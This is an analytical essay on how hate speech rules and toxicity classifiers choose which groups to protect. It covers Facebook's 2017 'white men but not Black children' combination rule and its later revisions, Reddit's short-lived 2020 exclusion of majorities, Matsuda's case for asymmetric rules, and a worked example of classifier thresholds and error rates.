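# Protected groups in definitions of hate speech and toxicity: platform rules, classifiers and AI training

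## What a definition of hate speech has to decide

Hate speech is an attack on people because of a characteristic they share, such as race, religion or sex. Most large online platforms prohibit it, many countries punish its worst forms, and companies and researchers train software to find it. They have never agreed on one definition. The same sentence can break one rule against hate speech and be allowed under another, because only the first rule covers the group under attack.

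A trait listed in a hate speech rule is a *protected characteristic*, and the people who share it are a *protected group*. A protected group need not be small or weak. If a rule lists sex, both men and women are protected groups. A group at a social disadvantage is usually called *marginalised*, and much of the argument about hate speech rules is over whether they should cover every protected group or only the marginalised ones.

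### Toxicity, harassment and hate speech

Toxicity is the broadest of these ideas. Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition doesn't mention groups. Harassment is abuse of any target, such as a referee or an ex-husband. Hate speech requires a link between the abuse and the target's membership of a group. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the threat "They should lock you up!" Someone may shout it at a member of a minority, but the words don't connect the threat to that minority. Adding a slur for the minority makes the connection and turns the threat into hate speech.

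In *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022) point out that when datasets group hate speech under a broad label such as "toxicity" or "abusive language", models tend to learn the more common categories, such as plain insults, and do worse on hate speech. In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) object to confusing hate with offence. Offence is one reader's feeling, but they argue that whether a sentence carries a sexist stereotype is a fact about the surrounding culture, so a reader who takes no offence at "women need to be protected" has not shown that the stereotype is absent. They want annotators (the people who label example texts) to record the two separately. Somebody still has to say what the culture's norms are, and Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that the borders are fuzzy.

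### The choices

Khurana and colleagues split the definition of hate speech into criteria that a researcher can set separately, then checked 20 English-language datasets against those criteria.

A definition of hate speech has to decide which characteristics to protect. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Comparing Platform Hate Speech Policies* (2020) found that platforms had largely converged on race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sexual orientation, gender, age and disability. Beyond these, the lists differed. Twitter had added caste, TikTok had added immigration status, and YouTube's 2019 policy also covered veterans and the victims of major violent events. National laws differ too. Belgium's criminal code, unlike the Dutch code, treats language as a basis for defining a group. Every list leaves people out, often on purpose. In *Hate Speech*, Ruscher (2024) asks whether the concept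 should extend to hatred of child molesters or terrorists, and who would get to decide.

A definition also has to decide whether to protect dominant groups as well as marginalised ones. A *symmetric* rule that lists race protects white and Black people equally. An *asymmetric* rule protects only marginalised groups, or protects them more strongly. Khurana and colleagues let a definition exclude dominant groups, treat them like everyone else, or cover them under stricter conditions, so that a call for violence against them counts but a milder attack doesn't. Only four of the 20 datasets explicitly limited themselves to non-dominant groups. One named Caucasians as a target. The other 15 left the question open, so annotators presumably decided for themselves, and not all in the same way.

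The case for asymmetry is that hateful sentences do more harm when they target people who lack the power to answer them, as Khurana and colleagues argue. Ruscher goes further and compares the hostility of low-status groups to self-defence. The analogy seems a weak guide for moderators, because self-defence is a response to a particular attacker, while an insult to all white men also targets many who have attacked nobody. Someone also has to decide which groups are dominant, and the answer varies by country. The Stanford Internet Observatory, discussing a 2020 Reddit rule that excluded majorities, noted that women are the majority in most countries and that a religious or ethnic minority sometimes rules everyone else.

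A definition must also specify which attacks count as hate speech. Nearly all include incitement to violence or hatred. Some also include incitement to discrimination, and Dutch law covers group insult. Incitement to violence can range from "Throw tomatoes at them!" to "Gun them down!", both examples from Khurana and colleagues. Scholars disagree about stereotypes. Cercas Curry and colleagues hold that a stereotype is what makes a statement hate speech. Ruscher thinks a stereotype is neither necessary nor sufficient. Rejoicing at deaths in another group is hateful without one, and calling librarians introverted is a stereotype that hardly anyone would call hateful. Many laws protect religious believers but allow attacks on their beliefs. Khurana and colleagues doubt that this distinction holds for a hashtag like #BanIslam.

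Their criteria do not cover mixed groups. "Black children" combines race, which is on almost every list, with age, which is on only some. "Women drivers" combines a sex with an activity. A rule can protect the whole group because one of its traits is listed, withdraw protection because another is unlisted, or make protection depend on which trait prompted the attack. Any rule with a list has to decide how to treat such groups, and the decisions can look very strange when written down.

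Finally, a definition has to decide whether the speaker matters. Members of a group sometimes take over a slur once aimed at them and use it without hostility (a *reclaimed slur*). Whether a use is reclaimed depends on the speaker and the setting, as Fortuna and colleagues stress, and readers often can't tell either from the text alone. The speaker's power may matter too, since a technology executive who disparages female engineers can do more harm than a stranger who posts the same words. None of the 20 datasets took the speaker into account, mostly because researchers usually have only the text.

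*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives a filled-in example of a definition. Its target is sexual orientation and it excludes dominant groups, so no remark about straight people counts as hate speech, however vicious. The text must contain a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur, and it must insult sexual minorities or incite violence, hate or discrimination. The researchers may ignore the speaker.

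### Where the lists come from

The model in international law is Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966. It requires states to prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Its drafters were responding to Nazi and Fascist propaganda, according to *Körero Whakamauähara*, a paper on hate speech, and later interpreters have read the three characteristics as part of a wider principle of equality. *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022) summarises the six-part test in the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN document on applying the article. A statement must meet all six criteria before it is a crime: context, speaker, intent, content and form, reach, and likelihood of harm. The "speaker" criterion concerns a person's standing with their audience, so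 the test is more relevant to the executive in the example above than to the reclaimed slur.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) obliges member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The list does not include sex, sexual orientation or disability. The wording covers majority and minority groups alike.

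Platform lists, with their mention of sex or gender, look more like American anti-discrimination law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It governs jobs rather than speech, but it is a clear example of a symmetric rule, as the Supreme Court confirmed in June 2025. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had alleged that her employer favoured gay colleagues, and a lower court required extra evidence from her because she belonged to a majority. The justices unanimously rejected that requirement. Justice Jackson wrote that Congress had protected every "individual" alike (quoted in Howe, *Supreme Court rules for straight woman*). The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), relates it to an old dispute about what makes discrimination wrong. The *anticlassification*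 view is that sorting people by a protected characteristic is itself wrong, while the *antisubordination* view is that the wrong lies in keeping a group down. The comment calls the Court's further move towards anticlassification regrettable. Symmetric and asymmetric hate speech rules differ in much the same way.

### The objection that a list takes sides

In 1990 several teenagers burned a cross inside the fenced yard of a Black family in St. Paul, Minnesota. The city charged one of them under an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger, alarm or resentment on the basis of race, color, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's courts had narrowed the ordinance to "fighting words", a kind of abuse that American governments may ban, but the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992).

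Justice Scalia's main objection, in his opinion for the Court, was to the list. The ordinance did not prohibit the same abuse when it was about political affiliation, union membership or homosexuality. He thought it worse that the list favoured one side of an argument. A protester could hold up a sign calling all "anti-Catholic bigots" misbegotten, but not one that said the same of all "papists". He wrote that the city had no authority to let one side "fight freestyle" while holding the other to the rules of boxing. St. Paul replied that it was protecting groups that had historically suffered discrimination. The Court called that interest compelling but still found the ordinance invalid. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result but not with this reasoning, thought the ordinance was aimed at injuries different in kind from those that other fighting words cause, an argument Scalia dismissed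 as wordplay.

Scalia's opinion is narrower than Ruscher's description, in which the fault was protecting certain groups and not others. Scalia allowed that a ban on fighting words directed at particular persons or groups might be valid if it met the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, but the city could not single out particular messages. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a private platform may choose which groups to list. The objection to protecting only some groups still has some force there, because a company that leaves political affiliation off its list has decided that users may say things about party members that they may not say about Catholics.

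The Stanford Internet Observatory identifies four approaches among platforms. Some protect vulnerable groups, some protect characteristics, some prohibit hate speech without defining it, and some have no policy on it. Protecting groups roughly corresponds to asymmetric rules, and protecting characteristics to symmetric ones. The difference is easy to miss because both kinds of policy consist largely of a list.

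### From a policy to a score

A platform with too many posts for human reviewers turns its policy into software. Staff or researchers first expand the policy into a labelling guideline with instructions and examples. Annotators apply the guideline to a sample of posts, often with three people to each post, and the majority's answer becomes the label. A model trained on those labels then gives every new post a score, such as a number between 0 and 1. Finally, someone picks a *threshold*, the score above which the platform flags or removes a post.

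Any gap in the policy affects the later steps in this chain. Khurana and colleagues use a distinction from Röttger and colleagues between *prescriptive* labelling, in which annotators follow strict criteria, and *descriptive* labelling, which invites their own opinions. Most of the datasets they examined are meant for training classifiers and so need prescriptive labelling, but many have definitions loose enough to let annotators' opinions in. Agreement among annotators doesn't solve this problem, because they may simply share an opinion. Fortuna and colleagues give the example of three annotators who all agree that cats are better than dogs.

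Classifiers err in two directions. A *false positive* is an acceptable post that the system flags, and a *false negative* is a violating post that it misses. Take an invented batch of 1,000 comments, of which 100 break the rule and 900 do not:

| Threshold | Violating comments flagged | Acceptable comments flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 30% | 2% |
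| 0.5 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% | 10% |

Lowering the threshold catches 20 more violations but also causes 72 more false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, half of the items the system flags are not violations.

An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between kinds of comments. Suppose that 100 of the 900 acceptable comments contain the word "gay", and that 10 of the 18 false alarms at the 0.8 threshold are among them. The false positive rate is then 10% for comments with that word and 1% for the rest. Fortuna and colleagues argue that real errors often affect marginalised people most, both when systems remove their posts and when systems leave up attacks on them.

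The error rates also depend on the definition. Suppose the rule is symmetric, exactly 10 of the 100 violating comments attack men, and the classifier flags all 10 at the 0.8 threshold. If the rule becomes asymmetric and no longer covers attacks on men, those 10 correct flags become false positives, even though the classifier's scores haven't changed. The false positive rate rises from 2% to about 3% (28 of 910), and the false negative rate rises from 30% to 33% (30 of 90).

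### Five test sentences

Most of these differences appear when the insult "[group] are disgusting" is applied to five groups: women, white men, Black children, immigrants and chess players. Women share a characteristic that is on nearly every list, and they are a marginalised group that is often also a majority. White men combine two listed characteristics and are the standard example of a dominant group. Black children show how a rule treats mixed groups. Immigrants are covered only if a rule lists immigration status or interprets national origin broadly enough to include it. Chess players are not on any list, so they show how a rule treats plain abuse. The insult contains no threat or call to action, so a rule limited to incitement may allow all five sentences.

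The verdicts in later sections come from applying the text of each rule to sentences with no known speaker or surrounding conversation. No model produced them, and a classifier trained to enforce a rule may score the same sentences quite differently.

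## Facebook's 2017 rules: why "white men" were protected and "Black children" were not

In June 2017 the news organisation ProPublica published internal documents that Facebook used to train the reviewers who decided whether reported posts stayed up. One slide was a quiz in which reviewers had to say whether Facebook protected female drivers, Black children or white men from hate speech, and the correct answer was white men.

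Angwin and Grassegger (2017), in *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*, discuss the quiz alongside two real decisions, both of which followed the rules as written. Facebook left up a post in which Clay Higgins, a US congressman, wrote of "radicalized" Muslims: "Hunt them, identify them, and kill them." It removed a post by the Boston poet and activist Didi Delgado that began "All white people are racist", and disabled Delgado's account for seven days.

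### Two lists and a rule for combining them

The slides sorted traits into two lists. ProPublica redrew them, and Facebook said the wording of newer versions might differ slightly.

| Protected | Not protected |
|---|---|
| Race | Social class |
| Sex | Occupation |
| Gender identity | Appearance |
| Sexual orientation | Age |
| Serious disability or disease | Political ideology |
| Religious affiliation | Religions |
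| National origin | Countries |
| Ethnicity | Continental origin |

Religion and nationality seem to appear among both the protected and unprotected categories because Facebook protected people but allowed attacks on religions and countries. In an example from Gizmodo's *Leaked Facebook Rules Reveal Why It Won't Protect Black Children*, "Christians are assholes" broke the rules but "Christianity is for assholes" did not. The treatment of continental origin is harder to explain. Facebook prohibited insults to Nigerians but apparently allowed insults to Africans unless the reviewer took them to be about race.

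Facebook removed seven kinds of attack on protected groups: calls for violence, calls for exclusion, calls for segregation, degrading generalisations, dismissing, cursing and slurs.

Many insults name a group by more than one trait, so reviewers also needed a rule for combinations. The slides gave it as sums, which GOOD, an online magazine, reproduced. Protected plus protected equals protected, and protected plus unprotected equals unprotected. In logical terms the rule is a conjunction. If traits *t*₁ to *t*ₙ define a group, then:

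protected(group) = listed(*t*₁) AND listed(*t*₂) AND … AND listed(*t*ₙ)

A single unlisted trait makes the whole expression false.

| Group | Traits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White men | race (listed), sex (listed) | protected |
| Female drivers | sex (listed), driving (unlisted) | unprotected |
| Black children | race (listed), age (unlisted) | unprotected |
| Radicalised Muslims | religious affiliation (listed), being radicalised (unlisted) | unprotected |

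The rule treated white and Black people alike. It protected Black women as well as white men, and it protected neither white children nor Black children. "Rich white men" were also unprotected, because social class was not a listed trait. The quiz looks so bad because it compares white men, a group defined by two listed traits, with Black children, a group defined by only one.

The main flaw in the rules was that adding detail to the description of a group could only reduce its protection. Someone could insult women within the rules by adding an unlisted trait, as in "women drivers." A person familiar with the decision told ProPublica that subgroups such as female drivers hadn't seemed especially sensitive, and that the default was to allow speech. That is reasonable when the complaint is about driving. It is not reasonable for Black children, because someone who insults Black children rather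 than children in general has chosen them by race, and it is even less so for Higgins's post, which called for killing.

Replacing AND with OR would protect too many groups, because a single listed trait would be enough. "Irish politicians are liars" would be hate speech because the politicians are Irish. A better rule would depend on which trait prompted the attack, but reviewers would have to judge motive, and Facebook's reviewers had only seconds for each post.

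### "Filthy" but not "filth"

After large numbers of Syrians began arriving in Europe, Facebook made migrants a "quasi-protected" category. Reviewers removed calls for violence against migrants and generalisations that dehumanised them, but left up calls to exclude them and generalisations that were degrading but not dehumanising. According to one document, users could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth", because Facebook prohibited comparisons to filth or disease only "in the noun form". Presumably, the reasoning was that a noun equates people with a thing, while an adjective describes them.

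The moderators' handbook said Facebook wanted to allow "broad discussions on migrants and immigration", a "hot topic in upcoming elections", according to the news agency JTA, which was quoting the Guardian's report on leaked documents. That is a good reason to allow calls for exclusion, since closing a border is an ordinary political demand, but a poor one to allow the word "filthy", which adds nothing to a debate about borders.

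Facebook also had rules for combining the new status with the others. Protected plus quasi-protected made quasi-protected, and unprotected plus quasi-protected made unprotected, so a group had the status of its least protected trait. Muslim migrants were therefore quasi-protected. Teenage migrants were unprotected, although migrants in general were quasi-protected.

After the Paris attacks of November 2015, Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, used Facebook to call for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. The post appeared to break Facebook's rule against calls for exclusion, but people familiar with the matter told ProPublica that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, let it stand as political discourse. Another person close to the decision said the exception for subgroups may have helped keep the post up, because its target could be read as Muslim immigrants. That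 group was only quasi-protected, and Facebook allowed calls to exclude quasi-protected groups.

### One standard for the whole world

Facebook's list covered every race and both sexes. Monika Bickert, the company's head of global policy management, conceded that the policies "do not always lead to perfect outcomes" but said this came with setting rules for a global community whose members disagree about what people should be free to post. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* adds that white men are not numerous or historically powerful everywhere. A worldwide rule that protected only marginalised groups would need a separate list for each country, and the company tried to avoid geographical rules because posts on Facebook constantly cross borders.

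Danielle Citron, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, replied that colour-blind rules "protect the people who least need it" and withdraw protection from those who need it. Delgado's case supports her argument, because people who complain about racism often name white people as a group, and a colour-blind rule treats some of those complaints as attacks.

Angwin and Grassegger argued more broadly that the rules tended to favour elites and governments over activists and racial minorities, and that this suited Facebook, which needs governments not to block it. Much of their evidence concerns other matters, such as a rule (since dropped) against praising violent resistance to an occupation, and Facebook's blocking of Palestinian and Kashmiri accounts. This evidence may show that Facebook deferred to governments, but it has little bearing on whether a symmetric list of protected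 groups favours the powerful.

Slides from a later policy meeting, published by Facebook (2019), record a debate on whether to treat gender differently from the other protected characteristics. The company's research had found that people saw "boys are gross" as milder than "the trans community is gross", although both broke the rules. One proposal was to make gender quasi-protected, like immigration status. Staff tested this on a sample of posts and found that it would work against women, because Facebook would remove more attacks on men than on women. Men received more of the attacks that Facebook classed as dehumanising, such as "men are trash", while women received more of the less severe ones, such as statements of inferiority.

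Some outside experts wanted more protection for women than for men, and others wanted less protection for everyone. Many women's groups preferred the existing rule because they expected a backlash against special treatment. The working group kept the rule, partly because staff had trouble telling attacks on transgender and non-binary people from other attacks on gender. The slides are the company's own, but they suggest that treating men and women alike was a deliberate choice by then. They also show that a weaker rule can affect men and women unequally when they receive different kinds of abuse.

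### Errors in enforcement

Some decisions that angered users had nothing to do with the lists. Leslie Mac, who runs a service supporting Black activism, was locked out for a post telling white people that their silence about racism "is violence". The post doesn't appear to have broken any rule. Facebook apologised and restored the account after the news site TechCrunch wrote about the case.

Later in 2017 ProPublica collected more than 900 posts from readers and asked Facebook to explain its handling of 49 of them. According to ProPublica's *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, Facebook admitted that its reviewers had made the wrong call on 22 and defended its decisions on 19. Another six violated the rules, but no reviewer had ruled on them because users had flagged them incorrectly or the author had deleted them. Facebook said it lacked the information to respond on the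 last two. Readers sent in posts they thought Facebook had judged wrongly, so the 22 mistakes can't be used to estimate its overall error rate. Facebook was deleting about 66,000 posts reported as hate speech each week, and nobody outside the company could check a random sample.

Reviewers removed the comment "Death to the Muslims" after repeated reports, but approved an image with a caption saying that the only good Muslim was a dead one. Both broke Facebook's rules. Other inconsistencies came from the rules themselves. Facebook defended leaving up a photo that mocked a Black man with a fried-chicken bucket on his head and a caption in mock dialect, because it contained no specific attack on a protected group. It also defended removing "Men really are trash". Even reviewers who apply a literal list of attacks perfectly will remove a blunt insult to men and leave up a racist joke.

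### How Facebook repaired the rule

ProPublica reported in its follow-up that Facebook had responded to the June article by adding age to its protected characteristics. Other subgroups stayed unprotected, so users could still attack poor children or Indian taxi drivers. However, the detailed standards that Facebook published for the first time in April 2018, which Gizmodo Australia reprinted in full, do not list age. *Scope Creep* (2023), a Future of Free Speech study of platform policies by Jacob Mchangama, Abby Fanlo and Natalie Alkiviadou, dates the addition to March 2020. Facebook may have changed its internal guidance well before its public text.

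The 2018 standards also divided attacks into three tiers, which changed how subgroups were treated. Tier 1 covered violent and dehumanising speech, Tier 2 covered statements of inferiority, contempt or disgust, and Tier 3 covered slurs and calls for exclusion. Tier 1 protected "all subsets" of listed groups, except people described as having committed violent crimes or sexual offences. On a literal reading, Higgins's post would now have broken the rules, since "radicalized" describes beliefs and not a crime. Tier 2 did not mention subsets, so it was unclear whether it protected Black children.

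By February 2024, the standards of Facebook's parent company, Meta (2024), were more explicit. They treat age as a protected characteristic when a post mentions it along with another protected characteristic. They also give "some protections" to unlisted traits such as occupation in the same circumstances, a change that The Future of Free Speech dates to September 2020. An attack on Black children is thus an attack on a protected group, while an attack on children in general is not. Mchangama and his co-authors find it unclear why these traits are not protected on their own. A likely reason is that protecting them only in combination covers groups such as Black children without making every insult to teenagers or lawyers hate speech. Meta did not say which other unlisted traits qualify, so it is still uncertain whether poor Black people are protected as a group.

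Migrants kept their intermediate status. The 2024 standards protect refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers from "the most severe attacks" (Tier 1) and allow criticism of immigration policy. But Tier 1 now includes saying that a quasi-protected group has bad hygiene, which probably ends the distinction between "filthy" and "filth". Calls for exclusion are in Tier 2, so users may still call for migrants to be excluded.

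Facebook changed its automated enforcement in 2020 but kept the written rule symmetric. Meta's 2025 rewrite of the policy, *Hateful Conduct*, keeps the provisions on age, migrants and occupation.

### Longer lists on other platforms

Other companies were also extending their lists of protected characteristics. Mchangama and colleagues traced the policies of Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube from their beginnings to 2023. The average policy named fewer than five characteristics before 2011, eight by 2017 and twelve by 2020. YouTube's list grew from two in 2005 to fourteen in 2019. Twitter and Reddit, which banned hate speech late, started with long lists, perhaps because they copied other platforms.

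The range of prohibited attacks grew as well:

| Attack based on a protected characteristic | Platforms banning it in 2014 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement to or threats of violence | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Dehumanisation | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Slurs | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Contempt or disgust | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Mchangama and colleagues, who write for a free-speech project, criticize this growth. They argue that the policies now ban far more than the incitement that the International Covenant requires states to prohibit, although most of these companies have committed themselves to human rights standards. They suggest that one possible cause is what the legal scholar Eugene Volokh calls "censorship envy", in which a platform protects one group and others then ask for the same protection and are hard to refuse. They did not test this explanation and stress that their study is descriptive.

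Under a combination rule like Facebook's in 2017, adding a trait to the list also protects every group that combines it with a trait already listed. Adding age in full would have protected the elderly, as well as Black children, Jewish pensioners and teenage girls.

### The five test sentences

"[group] are disgusting" fits best as a degrading generalisation in the 2017 scheme. The 2024 standards list "disgusting" as an example of a Tier 2 attack.

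| Group | June 2017 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | removed | removed |
| White men | removed | removed |
| Black children | allowed | removed |
| Immigrants | allowed | allowed |
| Chess players | allowed | allowed |

The sentence about immigrants stays up under both versions because it degrades them without dehumanising them or calling for violence.

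## Reddit's 2020 rule that excluded majorities

On 29 June 2020 Reddit, a site made up of thousands of user-run forums called subreddits, introduced its first explicit rule against hate speech. The rule protected "marginalized or vulnerable groups" and said that majorities were not covered, whereas Facebook's written rules gave white people and Black people the same protection. Reddit removed the sentence about majorities after about two days.

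Reddit had long resisted such a rule. Steve Huffman, its chief executive, once told users that racism wasn't against the rules because the company policed behaviour, not beliefs. In 2014 the volunteer moderators of r/blackladies complained publicly that Reddit was failing to deal with constant racist posts, according to Fortune (2020). The pressure grew after the police killing of George Floyd. In June 2020 more than 600 subreddits signed an open letter asking for a sitewide policy against racism and slurs. Mchangama and colleagues think the letter helped bring about the new rule. When Reddit published the rule, it banned about 2,000 subreddits, including r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters with more than 790,000 users, and the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse.

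### The wording and its replacement

The rule banned communities and people that "promote hate based on identity or vulnerability". The biologist Jerry Coyne reproduced the text in *Reddit bans “hate speech” but only against certain groups* (2020), on the blog Why Evolution Is True. The rule covered groups based on race, religion, gender and eight other characteristics, including immigration status and pregnancy, as well as victims of major violent events. Reddit added that the rule "does not protect groups of people who are in the majority", but said little about which groups it meant.

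Several right-wing news sites reported the exclusion, and by 1 July Reddit had removed it. The company said it made the change "after digesting feedback" (Lagershausen, *Did Reddit revise its hate speech policies*). The new sentence denied people protection because of their conduct rather than the size of their group, excluding those who "promote attacks of hate" or "try to hide their hate in bad faith claims of discrimination".

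The replacement has lasted much longer. Mchangama and colleagues found no further change up to 2023, and Reddit gave the same wording in its report to the state of California for the last quarter of that year.

### What stayed asymmetric

The rule remained asymmetric after Reddit deleted one sentence. The 2024 version of Reddit's *Content Policy* still describes the site as a place for community, "not for attacking marginalized or vulnerable groups of people", but promises freedom from harassment to "everyone". The rule's four examples of hateful activity all target groups that fit the narrower description: people with physical disabilities, a racial minority, women, and people of color. The phrase about bad-faith claims probably also affects majorities most, since a complaint of discrimination against white people is the kind of claim a sceptical moderator would doubt.

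Read literally, though, the replacement protects everyone, because it defines marginalised or vulnerable groups as including groups based on race or gender. White people are a group based on race, and men a group based on gender. The June sentence ruled out this reading. Removing it made the reading possible again, so moderators can cite the text whether they remove an attack on white people or leave it up.

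Two other Reddit rules protect majorities. One bans incitement to violence against anyone, and the other, on harassment, covers "directing abuse at a person or group". But the harassment rule is about behaviour that shuts someone out of a conversation, which a general insult to men may not do if it is posted where nobody is arguing with a man. The exclusion of majorities therefore matters mainly for contempt that falls short of a threat or harassment.

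It is hard to tell how Reddit resolves the ambiguity in practice. In the last quarter of 2023, it removed about 270,000 items after users, staff or software flagged them as possible hate. Reddit breaks these removals down by format and by how the items were flagged, but not by the group attacked.

### Matsuda's argument for asymmetry

The legal case for asymmetric rules is much older than Reddit. In *Public Response to Racist Speech* (1989), Mari Matsuda, then a law professor at the University of Hawaii, argued that the United States should punish the worst racist speech, if necessary through the criminal law. She called tolerance of such speech a "psychic tax imposed on those least able to pay". On this view, free speech for racists mostly harms people other than those who praise it.

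Matsuda wanted the offence to be narrow and proposed that a message must meet all three of these criteria: it asserts racial inferiority, it targets a "historically oppressed group", and it is "persecutorial, hateful, and degrading". A scientific paper claiming that one race is less intelligent would meet the first criterion but, if it were free of hatred, not the third. Matsuda would leave such a paper to academic criticism.

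The criterion about oppressed groups rests on Matsuda's view that racism is the subordination of a group, justified by the idea that the group is inferior, and not just dislike of another race. On this view, racist speech does special harm because it works together with other means of keeping the group down, while an insult to a dominant group has no such system behind it. Matsuda's example is Malcolm X's description of white people as devils, which he later retracted. Matsuda accepts that such words hurt, but thinks they hurt less because white people can more easily retreat to company where they are safe from the attack.

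The criterion can also be defended on free-speech grounds, because each extra condition reduces what the state may punish. Matsuda would leave hateful speech that doesn't meet all three criteria to private remedies such as counter-speech and boycotts. A symmetric law would punish more speech, including some angry speech by the people it was supposed to help, as Facebook's rules later did in Didi Delgado's case.

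Reddit's June rule resembled only one of Matsuda's criteria, the one about the target. Reddit never defined "hate", and its rule did not require a claim of inferiority or the language of persecution. This weakens the free-speech argument as a defence of the rule, because Matsuda's scheme treats groups differently only when the speech is extreme, while a broad rule also does so for ordinary contempt, where users notice the difference every day.

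### Equal treatment

Coyne objected to the June rule on principle: "Bigotry and hate are bigotry and hate, no matter who the target." He noted that Reddit prohibited posts describing a racial minority as subhuman but would apparently allow the same description of a racial majority.

Matsuda argues that attacks on dominant groups do less harm, which is plausible as a generalisation. But less harm justifies a higher threshold for removing such posts, not a complete exemption. Criminal law often leaves lesser harms unpunished because its penalties are severe. Losing a comment is a mild penalty, so it is harder to justify leaving up a post that calls white people subhuman.

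The generalisation also fails for some individuals. Matsuda argues that a wealthy member of an oppressed group still feels the "downward tug" of the group's status, which is a good reason not to exclude that person. This argument does not settle the case of a poor white person who has little of the dominant group's comfort and nowhere safe to withdraw to. Matsuda lists poor whites among the confusing cases but mainly replies that subordination is still a real condition that courts can identify.

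Defenders of asymmetry can answer that equal rules have unequal effects when groups start from unequal positions, and that a site may prioritize the users whom abuse is most likely to drive away. The campaign group UltraViolet (2020), which had met Huffman the week before, praised Reddit for "formally defining marginalized, vulnerable identity groups". The moderators of r/blackladies had asked for help with a problem that few forums for white users were likely to have on the same scale. That is a good argument for putting more effort into policing attacks on minorities, but a site can do so without stating in its rules that other groups have no protection. Facebook introduced this kind of asymmetry in its automated enforcement the same year.

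*Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that scholars and practitioners agree hate speech targets socially marginalised groups, but the definition it adopts covers attacks based on gender, race, religion and other attributes, and does not require the target to be marginalised. A dataset used in *To Jev or Not?* (2026) excludes men, white people and heterosexuals as targets of hate.

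### Hostility between minorities

Reddit's rule was asymmetric only in whom it protected, so it didn't excuse attackers who belonged to an oppressed group. A Black user who attacked Jews, or a Jewish user who attacked Muslims, would break it like anyone else, at least in a country where the target was a minority.

Matsuda's three criteria do not mention the speaker, but the discussion of hard cases relies on a "victim's privilege" for hateful speech that comes out of oppression. Matsuda is inclined to withdraw this privilege when one subordinated group attacks another in the language of persecution and racial inferiority. Angry speech by Zionists keeps the privilege if the anger comes from the Jewish experience of persecution, but loses it if the speaker appeals to general white supremacy and so sides with a dominant group.

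A court could hear evidence about who was speaking and why, but a moderator usually has only a username and a few lines of text, so a rule for Reddit could hardly include this part of Matsuda's scheme. Leaving it out makes the rule easier to apply but also leaves unprotected some speech that Matsuda wanted to protect, such as angry speech by one persecuted group about another.

### Which majority?

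The word "majority" was a more basic problem, because a group is a majority only relative to some population. Women are 50.8% of the US population, the figure Coyne cited, but men slightly outnumber women worldwide. A moderator who applied the June sentence literally to the US population would have protected men but not women. Reddit clearly didn't intend this, because one of its examples of hateful activity was a comment arguing that the rape of women should be acceptable.

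The same problem is harder with religion, because Jews are a majority in Israel and a small minority everywhere else. Coyne asked whether users in Israel would be free to "go after Jews". If "majority" means a majority in the reader's country, a post insulting Jews would be allowed in Israel and prohibited in France. If it means a majority in the author's country, only users in Israel could insult Jews. If it means a majority of the world's population, the rule protects Jews everywhere, but it also protects white people, who are a minority worldwide. A reader of Coyne's post raised the problem for smaller populations, asking about Black residents of a city district where they are the majority.

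Reddit may have meant "dominant group" when it wrote "majority", not the larger group. Matsuda had seen this problem, and the 1989 article uses "outsider" instead of "minority" because the people it describes are often numerous. One of its examples of an acknowledged wrong is white minority rule in South Africa. Read literally, Reddit's sentence would have left Black South Africans under apartheid unprotected while protecting the white minority that ruled them. Matsuda's criterion gives the right result because it depends on whether a group is oppressed.

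Defining protected groups by power instead of numbers leaves the geographical problem, because a religious group may govern one country and be persecuted in another. Matsuda recognises such variation even within the United States, where Catholics were relatively free from discrimination in some communities and faced "vile bigotry" in others. She would have courts look at the local facts. A court can identify those facts because a prosecution takes place in a particular location. On Reddit it may be unclear which location matters, since an English-language post may have an author in India, a target in Pakistan and most of its readers in the United States.

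A worldwide rule could protect any group that is oppressed somewhere. It would cover Jews, Muslims, Hindus and Christians, all of whom face persecution in some countries. For religion, this would be close to a symmetric rule, since few large faiths would be left out.

### Who decides

Matsuda says that deciding which groups are subordinated is like the other difficult findings of fact that courts make. The evidence would include a group's wealth, health, mobility and survival rates. If a formerly oppressed group became dominant or reached equality, its members would lose the special allowance for their anger. Matsuda recognises that the indicators can conflict, as when Jews who have attained equality at work still face harassment and exclusion.

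This is a reasonable reply to the claim that nobody can ever know who is oppressed, but it is less helpful to a website. Reddit holds no hearings, and volunteers do much of its moderation. Volunteers and the filters they had configured were the first to remove 57% of the items that were flagged as possible hate in late 2023 and then taken down. Without an official list of dominant groups, each volunteer would have to decide whether Hindus or men count as dominant. An official list would make decisions more consistent, but Reddit would have to rank the world's religions and ethnic groups by power, publish the ranking, and defend it whenever a government changed.

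A symmetric rule also requires judgment, as Facebook's treatment of "radicalized" Muslims showed, but moderators don't have to decide who has power over whom. An asymmetric rule is therefore easier to justify in a national law, or in a forum whose members share a country and a history, than in a rule like Reddit's, which applied to everyone on the site.

### The five test sentences

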